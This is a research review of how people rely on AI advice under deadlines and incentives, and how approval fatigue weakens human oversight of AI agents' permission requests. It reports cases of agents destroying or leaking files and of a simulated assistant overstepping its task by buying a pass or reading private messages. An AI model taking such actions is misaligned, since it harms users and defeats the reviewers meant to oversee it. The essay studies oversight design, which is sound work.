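Psychologists often describe quick decisions with a drift diffusion model, in which a person collects evidence until one answer leads by a large enough margin. Advice can give one answer a head start. Suppose each clue a person notices has a 60% chance of pointing to the right answer. A patient person decides when one answer leads by four clues, a hurried person when it leads by two, and both count the AI's advice as one clue before they begin. Their chances of reaching the right answer are:

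| | Patient | Hurried |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 84% | 69% |
| Right advice | 90% | 88% |
| Wrong advice | 73% | 42% |

Hurrying does little harm when the AI's advice is right, because the advice makes up for the clues the operator misses. It does a lot of harm when the advice is wrong, because the operator has less evidence to weigh against it. Hurried operators don't trust the AI any more than unhurried ones do.

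*Under Pressure* (van Rossum, 2025), a master's thesis that used this kind of model, found a less tidy pattern in real decisions. Seventy-four people judged patterns resembling QR codes, with advice from either an AI or a human. Advice worked mainly by biasing people toward one answer before they weighed the evidence. With enough time, people tended to disagree with an AI that was right only 60% of the time. Time pressure reduced that tendency but did not make people rely more on an AI that was right 80% of the time.

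Time pressure might also make people less sure of their own view, and confidence clearly affects how much they rely on advice. Hua and colleagues asked people to compare faces with help from a recognition system. Participants switched to match the system on 33% of the pairs it got wrong when they had called their first answer a guess, compared with 6.7% when they had said they were definitely right. But participants were about equally confident at every time limit, so the experiment doesn't show that hurrying lowered their confidence.

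In *Trust the AI, Doubt Yourself*, Shajari, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 30 students advise an AI that was playing Pac-Man, with unlimited time to respond in one round and five seconds in the other. Eight of the 15 students who began with the rushed round said afterwards that their self-confidence had fallen, compared with none of the 15 who began with the unhurried round. Both groups faced the same time pressure, so the difference came from the order of the rounds. The researchers did not test whether the less confident students would have followed an AI's advice more.

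### When checking pays

Relying more on an AI under a deadline can be sensible. Checking its output pays when:

chance the AI is wrong × chance a check finds the error × loss from the error > cost of the time

Suppose a clerk reviews payments that an AI has prepared. The AI gets 5% of them wrong, checking catches 60% of the errors, and each error that gets through costs $200. Checking a payment therefore saves 0.05 × 0.6 × $200 = $6 on average, before counting the clerk's time. That time might cost $4 on a quiet day, which makes the check worthwhile, but $8 on the last day of the month, when checking would delay other payments.

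A clerk who follows this rule will check less at the end of the month and accept more of the AI's errors. Over-reliance will therefore rise, but the clerk's decision to check less is not a mistake. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They also accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best choice.

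The clerk can also use the rule to decide which payments to check. When a check costs $8, it is worth doing only if the chance of an error is above 8 ÷ (0.6 × 200), or about 6.7%. At $4, the cutoff is 3.3%. If the clerk can tell which payments look doubtful, the best response to a deadline is to keep checking those and approve the rest. A deadline does more harm if it makes people less selective about what they check.

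The calculation leaves out two things that can lower the value of checking. A rushed check may find fewer errors. If it finds 30% of them instead of 60%, its value falls from $6 to $3. Checks can also introduce errors. If the clerk wrongly changes 2% of the correct payments, and each wrong change costs $200, the expected loss per check is 0.95 × 0.02 × $200 = $3.80. This lowers the value of a check that finds 60% of errors from $6 to $2.20.

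### Trading accuracy for speed

Swaroop and colleagues designed a task in which speed mattered. Participants played doctors and had to treat as many sick aliens as they could. They had to work out the best medicine for each alien from a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules. A second medicine was acceptable but not as good. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Each recommendation came with a short explanation.

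Some participants saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle, and others saw it only after giving a first answer. A third group had no AI, and a fourth got a random mixture of these arrangements. The researchers measured over-reliance as how often people gave the AI's answer when it was not the best one.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers on the screen in alternate shifts. One timer counted down the shift, and the other showed a recommended 60 seconds per alien, though participants could take longer. Among people who saw the advice first, over-reliance was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

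But people who had worked a timed shift kept working quickly after the timers were gone, so the later untimed shifts did not measure unhurried work. Similarly, an organisation that compares busy and quiet weeks may underestimate the effect of pressure if its staff keep their busy-week habits in quiet weeks.

The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which 316 people worked a single 20-minute session, either with timers throughout or without them. With timers, over-reliance rose from 41% to 59% (p = 0.008) among people who saw the advice first, but only from 36% to 44% among those who answered first. In the group with mixed arrangements, it was 50% without timers and 44% with them.

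The extra over-reliance came with a large gain in speed. In the table's accuracy figures, an acceptable medicine counts as half right. The last column is an estimate of how many points a typical person would earn in 20 minutes, calculated from the average accuracy and time.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Points in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no timers | 66% | 86 | 9 |
| No AI, timers | 51% | 44 | 14 |
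| Advice first, no timers | 77% | 76 | 12 |
| Advice first, timers | 74% | 41 | 22 |
| Own answer first, no timers | 79% | 79 | 12 |
| Own answer first, timers | 76% | 55 | 17 |

People who saw the advice first and worked against the clock accepted the most errors, but they also treated the most aliens correctly. This arrangement was best if the aliens people didn't get to would have gone untreated. It was a poor one if every alien would eventually get a doctor, because speed would then have no benefit and accuracy was three points lower than without timers. It was also poor if a wrong medicine is much worse than none, because people who treated more aliens made more mistakes in total.

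Swaroop and colleagues also found that people who over-relied on the AI in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second half. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group, the more reliant half scored 55% on hard puzzles under time pressure when they saw the advice first, and 70% when they had to answer first. The less reliant half did about equally well either way and worked faster with the advice first. Requiring everyone to answer before seeing the AI's advice might therefore help some operators but only slow others down.

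### More switching, but not clearly more errors

In an experiment by Hua and colleagues, 129 people judged whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants answered, saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer, with no time limit on either answer. The researchers told them truthfully that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

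First answers were less accurate after shorter viewing, with about 68% right after 10 seconds and 63% after 2 seconds. Seeing the system's verdict narrowed the gap, raising accuracy to 79.8% and 77.6% respectively. People changed their answer on 14.8% of pairs after the 10-second view and 17.7% after the 2-second view. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance, but also note that worse first answers differ from an accurate system's verdicts more often. Some of the extra switching happened because people had more mistakes to correct.

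Hua and colleagues found no significant increase in people's acceptance of the system's errors under greater time pressure, though they had expected one. However, the system was wrong on only two pairs at each viewing time. On those pairs, its wrong verdict reduced people's accuracy by 31.1% of its starting level after 10 seconds of viewing and by 44.4% after 2 seconds.

That difference would matter if it were real. But by a rough calculation, each viewing time produced only about 115 cases in which the person's first answer was right and the AI's verdict was wrong. Reliably detecting even a somewhat larger fall takes about 170 such cases. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that time pressure doesn't change how often people accept the AI's errors.

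Under-reliance lowered these participants' accuracy more than over-reliance did. When their first answer was wrong and the system's verdict was right, they corrected their answer only about half the time. Following the system every time would have given them a score of 92.3%, well above their average at any viewing time. The images had disappeared, so participants couldn't check a verdict by looking again, and trusting a system with that known accuracy was usually the better choice. Time pressure made them slightly more likely to do so.

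Results from professionals are similar. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's predictions. Both times, they had a time limit on half of the images. The predictions came from a real image-recognition model that did well on only about half of the images.

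The AI improved the experts' estimates overall and reduced the harm from time pressure. The experts also relied on it significantly more when time was short, although their own earlier estimates still had slightly more influence than the AI's predictions. More experienced experts relied on it less.

Rosbach and colleagues counted serious errors using a cutoff of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In about 7% of estimates, an expert switched from the right side of the cutoff to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI prediction. This happened no more often under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

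This result also rests on small numbers, since 7% of 560 estimates is only about 39 reversals, split between the two time conditions. No group repeated the task without AI, so some reversals may have occurred because people estimate percentages inconsistently by eye. The result suggests that an error count may miss part of the harm, because a deadline could make errors larger without making them more common.

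### When consulting the AI takes time

In the experiments described so far, the AI's answer appeared automatically. A chatbot user has to type a question and read the reply, which takes time, so a deadline could make people consult the AI less.

Shaw and Nave studied this with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In their first study, 359 people each attempted seven puzzles, and about two-thirds of them could use ChatGPT within the survey. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way. Participants opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of the chatbot's right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

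The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot avoids this problem. People without it solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who had it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Both of these figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 out of 100, although about half of its answers were wrong.

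The second study added a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle for 228 of its 485 participants. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle. The limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% on the puzzle without the chatbot, and from 51.9% to 38.9% on the others. Participants opened the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles with the limit and 53.9% without it, so they did not use it more to make up for the lost time.

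Shaw and Nave also tested whether time pressure made people less selective about which answers they followed:

| Among people who opened the chat | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a right answer | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Followed a wrong answer | 74.6% | 72.3% |

Without the time limit, people followed the chatbot's right answers somewhat more often than its wrong ones, but with the limit they followed the wrong ones more often. This change may be due to chance (p = 0.102), so it is unclear whether the limit affected how selectively people followed the advice. There is no sign that they followed the chatbot more overall with the limit.

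Timeouts make these results harder to interpret because Shaw and Nave scored unanswered puzzles as wrong. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, accuracy when the chatbot gave a wrong answer fell from 20.4% without the time limit to 12.1% with it. Some of these people may have accepted more wrong answers, while others may have run out of time while working out the right one. Reporting timeouts separately would show how much of the fall came from over-reliance.

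The same group's accuracy when the chatbot was right fell from 80.0% to 71.3%. Shaw and Nave conclude that an accurate AI can buffer people against time pressure, and 71.3% is far above the 32.6% that participants scored on the puzzle without a chatbot. But the protection was incomplete, and people chose how often to use the chatbot. The gap in accuracy between right and wrong advice was almost 60 points both with and without the time limit. The head-start model predicts a wider gap under time pressure, so either it doesn't describe chatbot use well or the timeouts obscured the effect.

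A chatbot can be more useful under a deadline when the task involves a lot of reading. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a polluter's settlement offer. They had either 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents and write an essay justifying their decision. Each person had a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references and judgments about whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for mistakes.

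With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot for the first third of the time scored an average of 3.80 and those who had it throughout scored 3.49, compared with 2.75 for people without it. With 30 minutes, people who began on their own tended to write better essays instead. The extra time helped people who began on their own a great deal, but only modestly helped those who had the chatbot from the start. With 30 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start also remembered less of the documents than those who never had it.

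Zhi and colleagues did not plant errors in the chatbot's answers and found no misrepresentations when they tested it, so their results concern useful help rather than over-reliance. The results suggest that removing a deadline may not be enough to make people examine the evidence. Giving reviewers more time might achieve little if they still read the AI's summary first.

### More reliance or worse choices?

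Haduong and Smith claim that the 30-second limit in their hotel-review experiment made people rely more on AI advice. About a third of the 302 participants got no explanation of the AI's advice, a third saw highlighted words, and a third read a short explanation written by ChatGPT.

The time limit was not very strict, but participants hurried more than they needed to, averaging 20 seconds per review with the limit and 30 without it. One participant wrote about the timed reviews, "I ended up relying on the AI's decision and just went with it."

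The overall results only partly fit that comment. Among people who received either kind of explanation, the time limit lowered both RAIR and RSR, so they corrected fewer of their own mistakes after right advice and gave up more right answers after wrong advice. If they had simply followed the AI more, RSR would have fallen but RAIR would have risen.

Suppose a participant disagrees with the AI 100 times, and the AI is right in half of those cases. If RAIR falls from 50% to 40% and RSR from 60% to 50%, the participant still follows the AI 45 times, but the advice is wrong in more of those cases. For people who got no explanation, RAIR hardly changed while RSR fell, which does fit a modest increase in reliance.

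Haduong and Smith's regressions can't isolate the effect of the time limit, because they use one variable for pressure that combines it with a separate condition involving financial penalties. The combined variable predicted lower RSR (p < 0.001) and slightly lower accuracy (p = 0.007), but did not reliably predict RAIR (p = 0.078). The RSR result, which they report in their regression table but do not discuss, is evidence that some kind of pressure made people give up more right answers.

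Researchers sometimes cite these experiments as if they all agreed. *Offloading Score* (2026), which proposes a new measure of reliance on AI, cites Swaroop, Haduong and Smith, Hua and earlier work by Rosbach among "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance on external tools. To test the measure, the researchers give people either one hour or four hours for a coding task, with 20 people in each condition, and expect a valid measure to produce higher scores in the one-hour condition. If a short deadline doesn't reliably increase reliance, a good measure could fail this test, and a bad one could pass because people with less time work differently in other ways.

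### When in the decision the pressure falls

Some of the disagreement makes more sense when the experiments are compared by what the time limit restricted.

| Experiment | What the limit restricted | Followed the AI more? | Accepted more errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment, advice first | The whole decision | Not reported separately | Yes |
| Hua and colleagues | Viewing the faces | Yes, partly because first answers were worse | Unclear |
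| Rosbach and colleagues | Estimating from the image | Yes | No more often, but the errors were larger |
| Shaw and Nave, second study | Asking the chatbot, reading and answering | No | Unclear |
| Haduong and Smith | The whole decision, including a first answer | Unclear | Probably, but the regressions combine time and penalties |

In a 2023 experiment by Cao and colleagues, people always answered before seeing the AI's advice and could then revise their answer. The experiment varied the time allowed for each step. According to Swaroop and colleagues, shortening the time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the advice, and shortening the time for revision usually reduced it. The results also depended on the task.

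A likely explanation is that people who run out of time keep whatever answer they already have. Someone who has committed to an answer and has five seconds to reconsider will probably keep it, even if the AI is right. But if they see the AI's answer before forming a view, it is the only answer they have. Time pressure could therefore cause under-reliance when people answer first and over-reliance when they see the AI's answer first.

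The apparent effect of time pressure also depends on how reliance is measured. Hua and colleagues treat the shorter X-ray searches in Rieger and Manzey's research as a sign of greater reliance, while Rosbach and colleagues list a 2022 paper by Rieger and Manzey as evidence that time pressure reduced reliance. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a hurried radiologist might search less of the image and still reject the aid's advice, with less evidence for doing so.

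## What happens when people must approve many AI actions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it edit files, run commands or send messages. Many agents ask the user's permission before taking such an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that 15 of 21 production systems do this. A single task can involve hundreds of actions, and the user has to answer the requests while doing other work.

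A person facing a stream of requests may have plenty of time for each one but not enough attention for all of them. Answering quickly doesn't clear the queue, because the agent resumes work and soon asks again. A deadline, by contrast, limits the time for one decision, and people usually know when they are rushing.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two filters for a coding agent, one that sends the reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. The second filter may flag more of the harmful actions but still protect the user less if the reviewer stops reading, which researchers call approval fatigue.

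### How approval becomes a habit

Harmful requests are rare. If one request in 200 is harmful, a careful operator reads and approves 199 harmless requests for each harmful one. By the rule for when checking is worthwhile, skimming may even be sensible when a mistake is easy to undo. But an operator who approves requests out of habit no longer considers whether that is the case.

Approval requests also often don't show what the action will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe a short command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but its effects depend entirely on what the script contains. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv,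 which it built from the raw invoices several steps earlier. Even someone who read the request carefully couldn't tell from it where the file's data came from.

Interruptions also slow the work, because the agent does nothing until the user answers. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a developer who complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of using an agent to save time.

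Many users eventually give blanket approval, either by turning the requests off or by allowing a whole class of commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of the coding agent's active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Blanket approval saves time on harmless requests, but it allows the rare one that the user would have refused.

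In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between approving actions repeatedly and trusting an automated reviewer that they could not inspect and had little control over.

### Evidence from software developers

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work said they read none of the agent's code and only tested it before release.

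Yet 76.6% said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain wider control of the system. The developers were volunteers describing their own behavior, and the researchers suspect that more of them had grown careless than said so. Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as a preference. A permission system that learned from a tired user's clicks could start automatically approving actions that the user had approved only out of habit.

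To study what happens when safeguards fail, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, dated February 2024 to March 2026 and mostly from the software site GitHub. Confirmed harm was described in 158 reports, and the other 132 described security flaws. The researchers classified 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent classify all 290, and reviewed the agent's labels.

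The user's review was one of the causes in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval request contained too little information for the user to judge it. Where the outcome was clear, 40% of cases involved data or secrets that nobody could recover.

These counts can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions used it. Automatic approval was a factor in 28% of the reports. If about a quarter of all sessions run without permission checks, as Anthropic's figure for Claude Code suggests, we would expect roughly that share even if automatic approval made no difference.

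A high approval rate, like a low override rate, can mean that people review carelessly or that the agent is reliable. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The company suspects that users approve actions without thinking, but the difference between these rates doesn't prove it, since a user can reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

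Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test, with 1,053 paid testers in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

This is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands, but weaker evidence that repetition is the cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. People who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request more often, so the later figure could include more people who were careless from the start. The testers also had no files of their own to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so we can't distinguish how well they spotted danger from how reluctant they were to refuse.

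Anthropic used the study to support replacing most requests with an automated reviewer called auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that constant requests don't keep people safe. He also pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through, and asked for more independent evidence on deliberate attacks.

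### Whether experience makes people better overseers

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to supervise it while doing their own job. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can review them, so the user takes shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says. Mitchell and colleagues add Bainbridge's point that people who only monitor lose their skills and lose track of the work, which makes the next request harder to judge. They conclude that developers and employers should design for the limits of human attention instead of telling users to double-check.

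The argument combines a loss of attention, which happens within a session and may recover with rest, and a loss of skill, which happens over months and takes practice to reverse. Anthropic's tester study fits the loss of attention. For the loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on developers' own accounts and on research into other uses of AI, including a study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. The claim that supervising agents does lasting damage to people's judgment is therefore plausible but less well supported.

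One reply is that people change how they oversee AI as they gain experience. The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of Claude Code use in late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that new users check each step, while experienced users let the agent run and intervene when something needs correcting.

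That reading is reasonable, but the interruptions don't show that experienced users catch more harmful actions. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. In a sample of interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption may also come too late to prevent a deletion. Some of the change may reflect who stayed, since people who disliked working with agents may have quit before their 750th session.

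Mitchell and colleagues answer the argument that people will adapt by contrasting agents with search engines. People learned to judge search results, but a search engine only returns pages to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up.

Both sides could be right, because experienced users may be better at steering the work but worse at noticing one dangerous command among hundreds. An experiment would help settle this by showing new and experienced users the same planted dangerous commands and counting how many each group refused.

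### Showing reviewers fewer requests

A reviewer with limited attention might catch more harmful actions by reviewing fewer actions. In an invented example, an agent takes 5,000 actions in a month, of which 100 are harmful. A reviewer who sees all of them catches 30 of the harmful ones. If a filter instead selects a fifth of the actions for review, including 70 of the harmful ones, and the reviewer catches 80% of those, the total caught rises to 56.

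| | All 5,000 shown | 1,000 shown |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 30 | 56 |
| Harmful actions shown but missed | 70 | 14 |
| Harmful actions never shown | 0 | 30 |

The filter raises the share of harmful actions caught from 30% to 56%, although 30 harmful actions now go ahead without anyone seeing them. The calculation assumes that nothing else checks those 30 actions, that all harmful actions do equal damage, and that the reviewer wrongly refuses no more harmless actions than before. It also assumes that a shorter queue makes the reviewer much more alert. That might happen partly because 7% of the requests the reviewer sees are now harmful, up from 2%.

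The result reverses if the filter is poor or the reviewer remains inattentive. If the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions in the queue, the filter must select at least 37.5% of all harmful actions to match the original 30% catch rate. A random fifth of the actions would contain only about 20 harmful ones, of which the reviewer would catch about 16. If the queue contains 70 harmful actions, the reviewer must catch at least 43% of them to match the original rate.

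Whether filtering prevents more damage also depends on how severe the actions are. Suppose the 30 actions that the filter misses are each four times as damaging as the others, and a reviewer who sees everything catches 30% of both groups. Showing everything would then prevent slightly more damage than filtering.

An experiment with 113 people from outside the software industry casts doubt on the assumption about alertness (Yan, 2026, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*). Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI reviewer had escalated, which included all seven oversteps. A third group set standing rules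 of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, and received 10.9 approval requests on average.

One group saw every action and blocked 59.6% of the oversteps. Another saw only the actions that an AI reviewer escalated, and blocked 53.9%. The reviewer had escalated every overstep and cut the queue by almost half, but there was no sign that people became more alert. People with standing rules blocked only about 40%. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then approved two-thirds of the oversteps they were asked about.

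The three arrangements in Yan's experiment differed in several ways, so we can't tell which feature of the standing rules caused the difference. Some participants may also have wanted the lounge pass. Handling 18 requests in about 11 minutes probably caused little fatigue for a shorter queue to relieve. Cutting the queue may help more when people face hundreds of requests a day, but the experiment didn't test that.

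### Explaining requests and resting reviewers

The evidence for better-explained requests is more encouraging. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them on actions that broke the user's instructions. People approved 55.0% of these forbidden actions when they saw an ordinary request, which gave only a short description. They approved 24.2% when the request quoted the user's original instruction, showed the exact action, and stated its combined effect with the agent's earlier steps. With this fuller request, people also refused more of the legitimate actions, 14% compared with 8%.

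Most of the improvement came from having the relevant facts. People who saw the same facts as a plain log in time order approved 32.5% of the forbidden actions, and the remaining gap between them and people who saw the summary could be due to chance. The study supports giving reviewers more information, but how much the summary adds is less clear. Half the requests were forbidden, which also gave participants good reason to stay alert. The study can't show whether people would still read the explanations after two hundred decisions, because it tested only twelve.

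Explanations take time to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the full explanation and 16 seconds with the ordinary request. In the invented example, reviewing 5,000 ordinary requests would take about 23 hours a month, and reviewing 1,000 explained ones would take about 9. An organisation that sends reviewers fewer requests can therefore give them time to read a full explanation of each one.

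Another way to reduce requests is to let the agent work first and have the user review the results later. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, it required 0.4 user responses per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and the agent succeeded about equally often. In 11 other tasks, an ordinary-looking command had destructive side effects. The agent detected and reversed them in eight of these tasks, and in the other three the system held the changes for the user to review.

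A program answered the permission requests in these tests, so the tests don't show whether a tired person would spot the damage in a final review. No one can undo a password leak, so Zhong and colleagues still require approval before an agent reads sensitive files.

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, and dividing long reviews into shifts. They take these ideas from research on fatigue and on other automated systems, and don't report trials with people supervising agents. Anthropic's tester data suggest that rotation alone would not be enough. Even if reviewers stayed as alert as the testers were early in a session, they would catch only about 17% of dangerous commands, though professionals protecting their own systems might do better.

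In the same data, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those 116, which gives a rough idea of how much a person adds to an automated reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Those reviews are rarer than routine requests, and the person doing them has more reason to read carefully.

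## How pay, accountability and liability change the use of AI advice

People who could lose something from a mistake have a reason to check an AI's work. Whether they check depends on exactly what their employer or a court rewards and punishes. Four kinds of incentive often occur together at work but have different effects.

| Incentive | Example | What it encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for accuracy | A bonus for each right decision | Checking, if checks find errors |
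| Penalty for error | A deduction for each wrong decision | Checking, or declining to decide where the rules allow it |
| Reward for throughput | A payment for each case finished | Approving the AI's output quickly |
| Blame that depends on the AI's advice | A written explanation for every override | Following the AI even when in doubt |

The extra effort of correcting an AI's label can have the same effect as the last of these, and so can an employer's target for how often workers agree with the AI.

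When someone has to choose between two answers, a 20-cent bonus for a right answer and a 20-cent deduction for a wrong one create almost the same incentive. Both make being right worth 20 cents more than being wrong, although people may feel the loss more strongly. The difference matters more when people can decline to answer, because declining avoids the deduction but gives up the bonus.

A reward for throughput can cancel out either one. In the earlier example, the clerk's checks of AI-prepared payments find an error 3% of the time. Suppose the clerk earns 50 cents per payment, and a check takes as long as processing another payment. Each check then costs the clerk 50 cents in lost pay, so checking is worthwhile only if a missed error would cost the clerk more than about $17. The employer loses $200 from each missed error, so it would want every payment checked.

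### Pay and feedback together

In their third study, Shaw and Nave gave 450 people the same kind of puzzles and chatbot as before. Of these, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also found out after every puzzle whether they had been right. The others got neither the money nor the feedback.

| Among people who opened the chat | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
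|---|---|---|
| Followed a right answer | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People with pay and feedback also followed more of the right answers, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity was about 1.2, compared with 0.3 for the others, while their threshold for rejecting advice was only slightly lower (0.8 compared with 1.0).

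People with pay and feedback still accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers. Among frequent users in this group (those who used the chatbot at least twice), accuracy was 84.8% when the chatbot was right and 40.6% when it was wrong, a gap of about 44 points. The gap was about 50 points for frequent users without pay or feedback.

Some of that gap is a benefit, because correct advice helps people who can't solve the puzzle themselves. Each person also did one puzzle without the chatbot, which makes it possible to separate the help from the harm.

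| Accuracy, all participants | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Chatbot set to be right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Chatbot set to be wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

Compared with having no chatbot, getting wrong advice from one lowered accuracy by 12 points without pay and feedback and by 19 points with them. The drop was larger with pay and feedback because they improved people's own reasoning more than they protected people from bad advice. These estimates are rough because each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot.

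The study can't show whether the pay or the feedback made the difference, because nobody received just one of them. Pay gives people a reason to think harder, but feedback could make them more careful even without pay, by showing those who followed the chatbot that it was wrong. The 22-point difference on the puzzle without a chatbot shows that people did more than learn to distrust the chatbot. Feedback could explain that difference too, because it might have taught them that the obvious answers to these puzzles were wrong.

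Testing one group with only pay and another with only feedback would show which caused the effect. Comparing answers to the first puzzle would also help, since nobody had received feedback yet. The answer matters to employers because a bonus is easier to arrange than immediate feedback. In child welfare, immediate feedback is usually impossible, so if feedback caused most of the effect in this study, a bonus alone would help less there than the study suggests.

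### When people can say "I don't know"

At work, the best response to doubtful AI output is often to admit uncertainty and ask someone else, but Shaw and Nave did not measure how often people declined to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026).

Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that the study's language model almost always got wrong. Participants could always write "I don't know" or leave the answer blank. In the first two experiments, which had no stakes, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. People who could ask the AI declined 6% and 3%.

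In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Share of questions declined | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes explained once | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Stakes shown with every question | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Stakes shown with every question, AI advice shown automatically | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

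Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of the stakes on how often people declined questions, but found no reliable evidence of this. When every question came with a reminder, the stakes raised the share of questions people declined by 9 percentage points without AI and 6 points with it. People with AI and money at stake still declined far less often than people with neither.

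With these payments, answering is worthwhile only for someone who is more than 50% likely to be right. In one experiment that also measured confidence, people with both AI and stakes rated theirs at 73.5 out of 100 on average, although only 17% of their answers were right. Someone that confident has no financial reason to decline to answer. A penalty for error makes people cautious only if they think they might be wrong, and the AI's answers removed much of that doubt.

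When reminders of the stakes appeared with every question, people without AI got 27% of questions right and about 32% wrong, declined 41%, and lost roughly half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and about 76% wrong, declined 8%, and lost about 6 cents per question.

In the same experiment, people with money at stake did ask for AI advice less often, on an average of 4.5 of the six questions compared with 5.3 for people without stakes. They answered 16% of questions correctly, compared with 11% for people without stakes. The stakes made no difference to accuracy among people who had no AI, so the improvement probably came from avoiding or rejecting the AI's answers.

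Sensible delegation may help explain Marcoccia and colleagues' results, though they reject that explanation because the advice was usually wrong. Participants never saw the model's name, and several stronger models that the researchers tested often answered all but one of the questions correctly. A person used to those models could reasonably expect an AI to know about films. Still, the advice lowered accuracy when there were no stakes, from 27.5% of questions for people without AI to 9.2% for people with it, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. The researchers acknowledge that people might decline more or less often with an AI that is usually correct.

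### Why higher stakes sometimes fail

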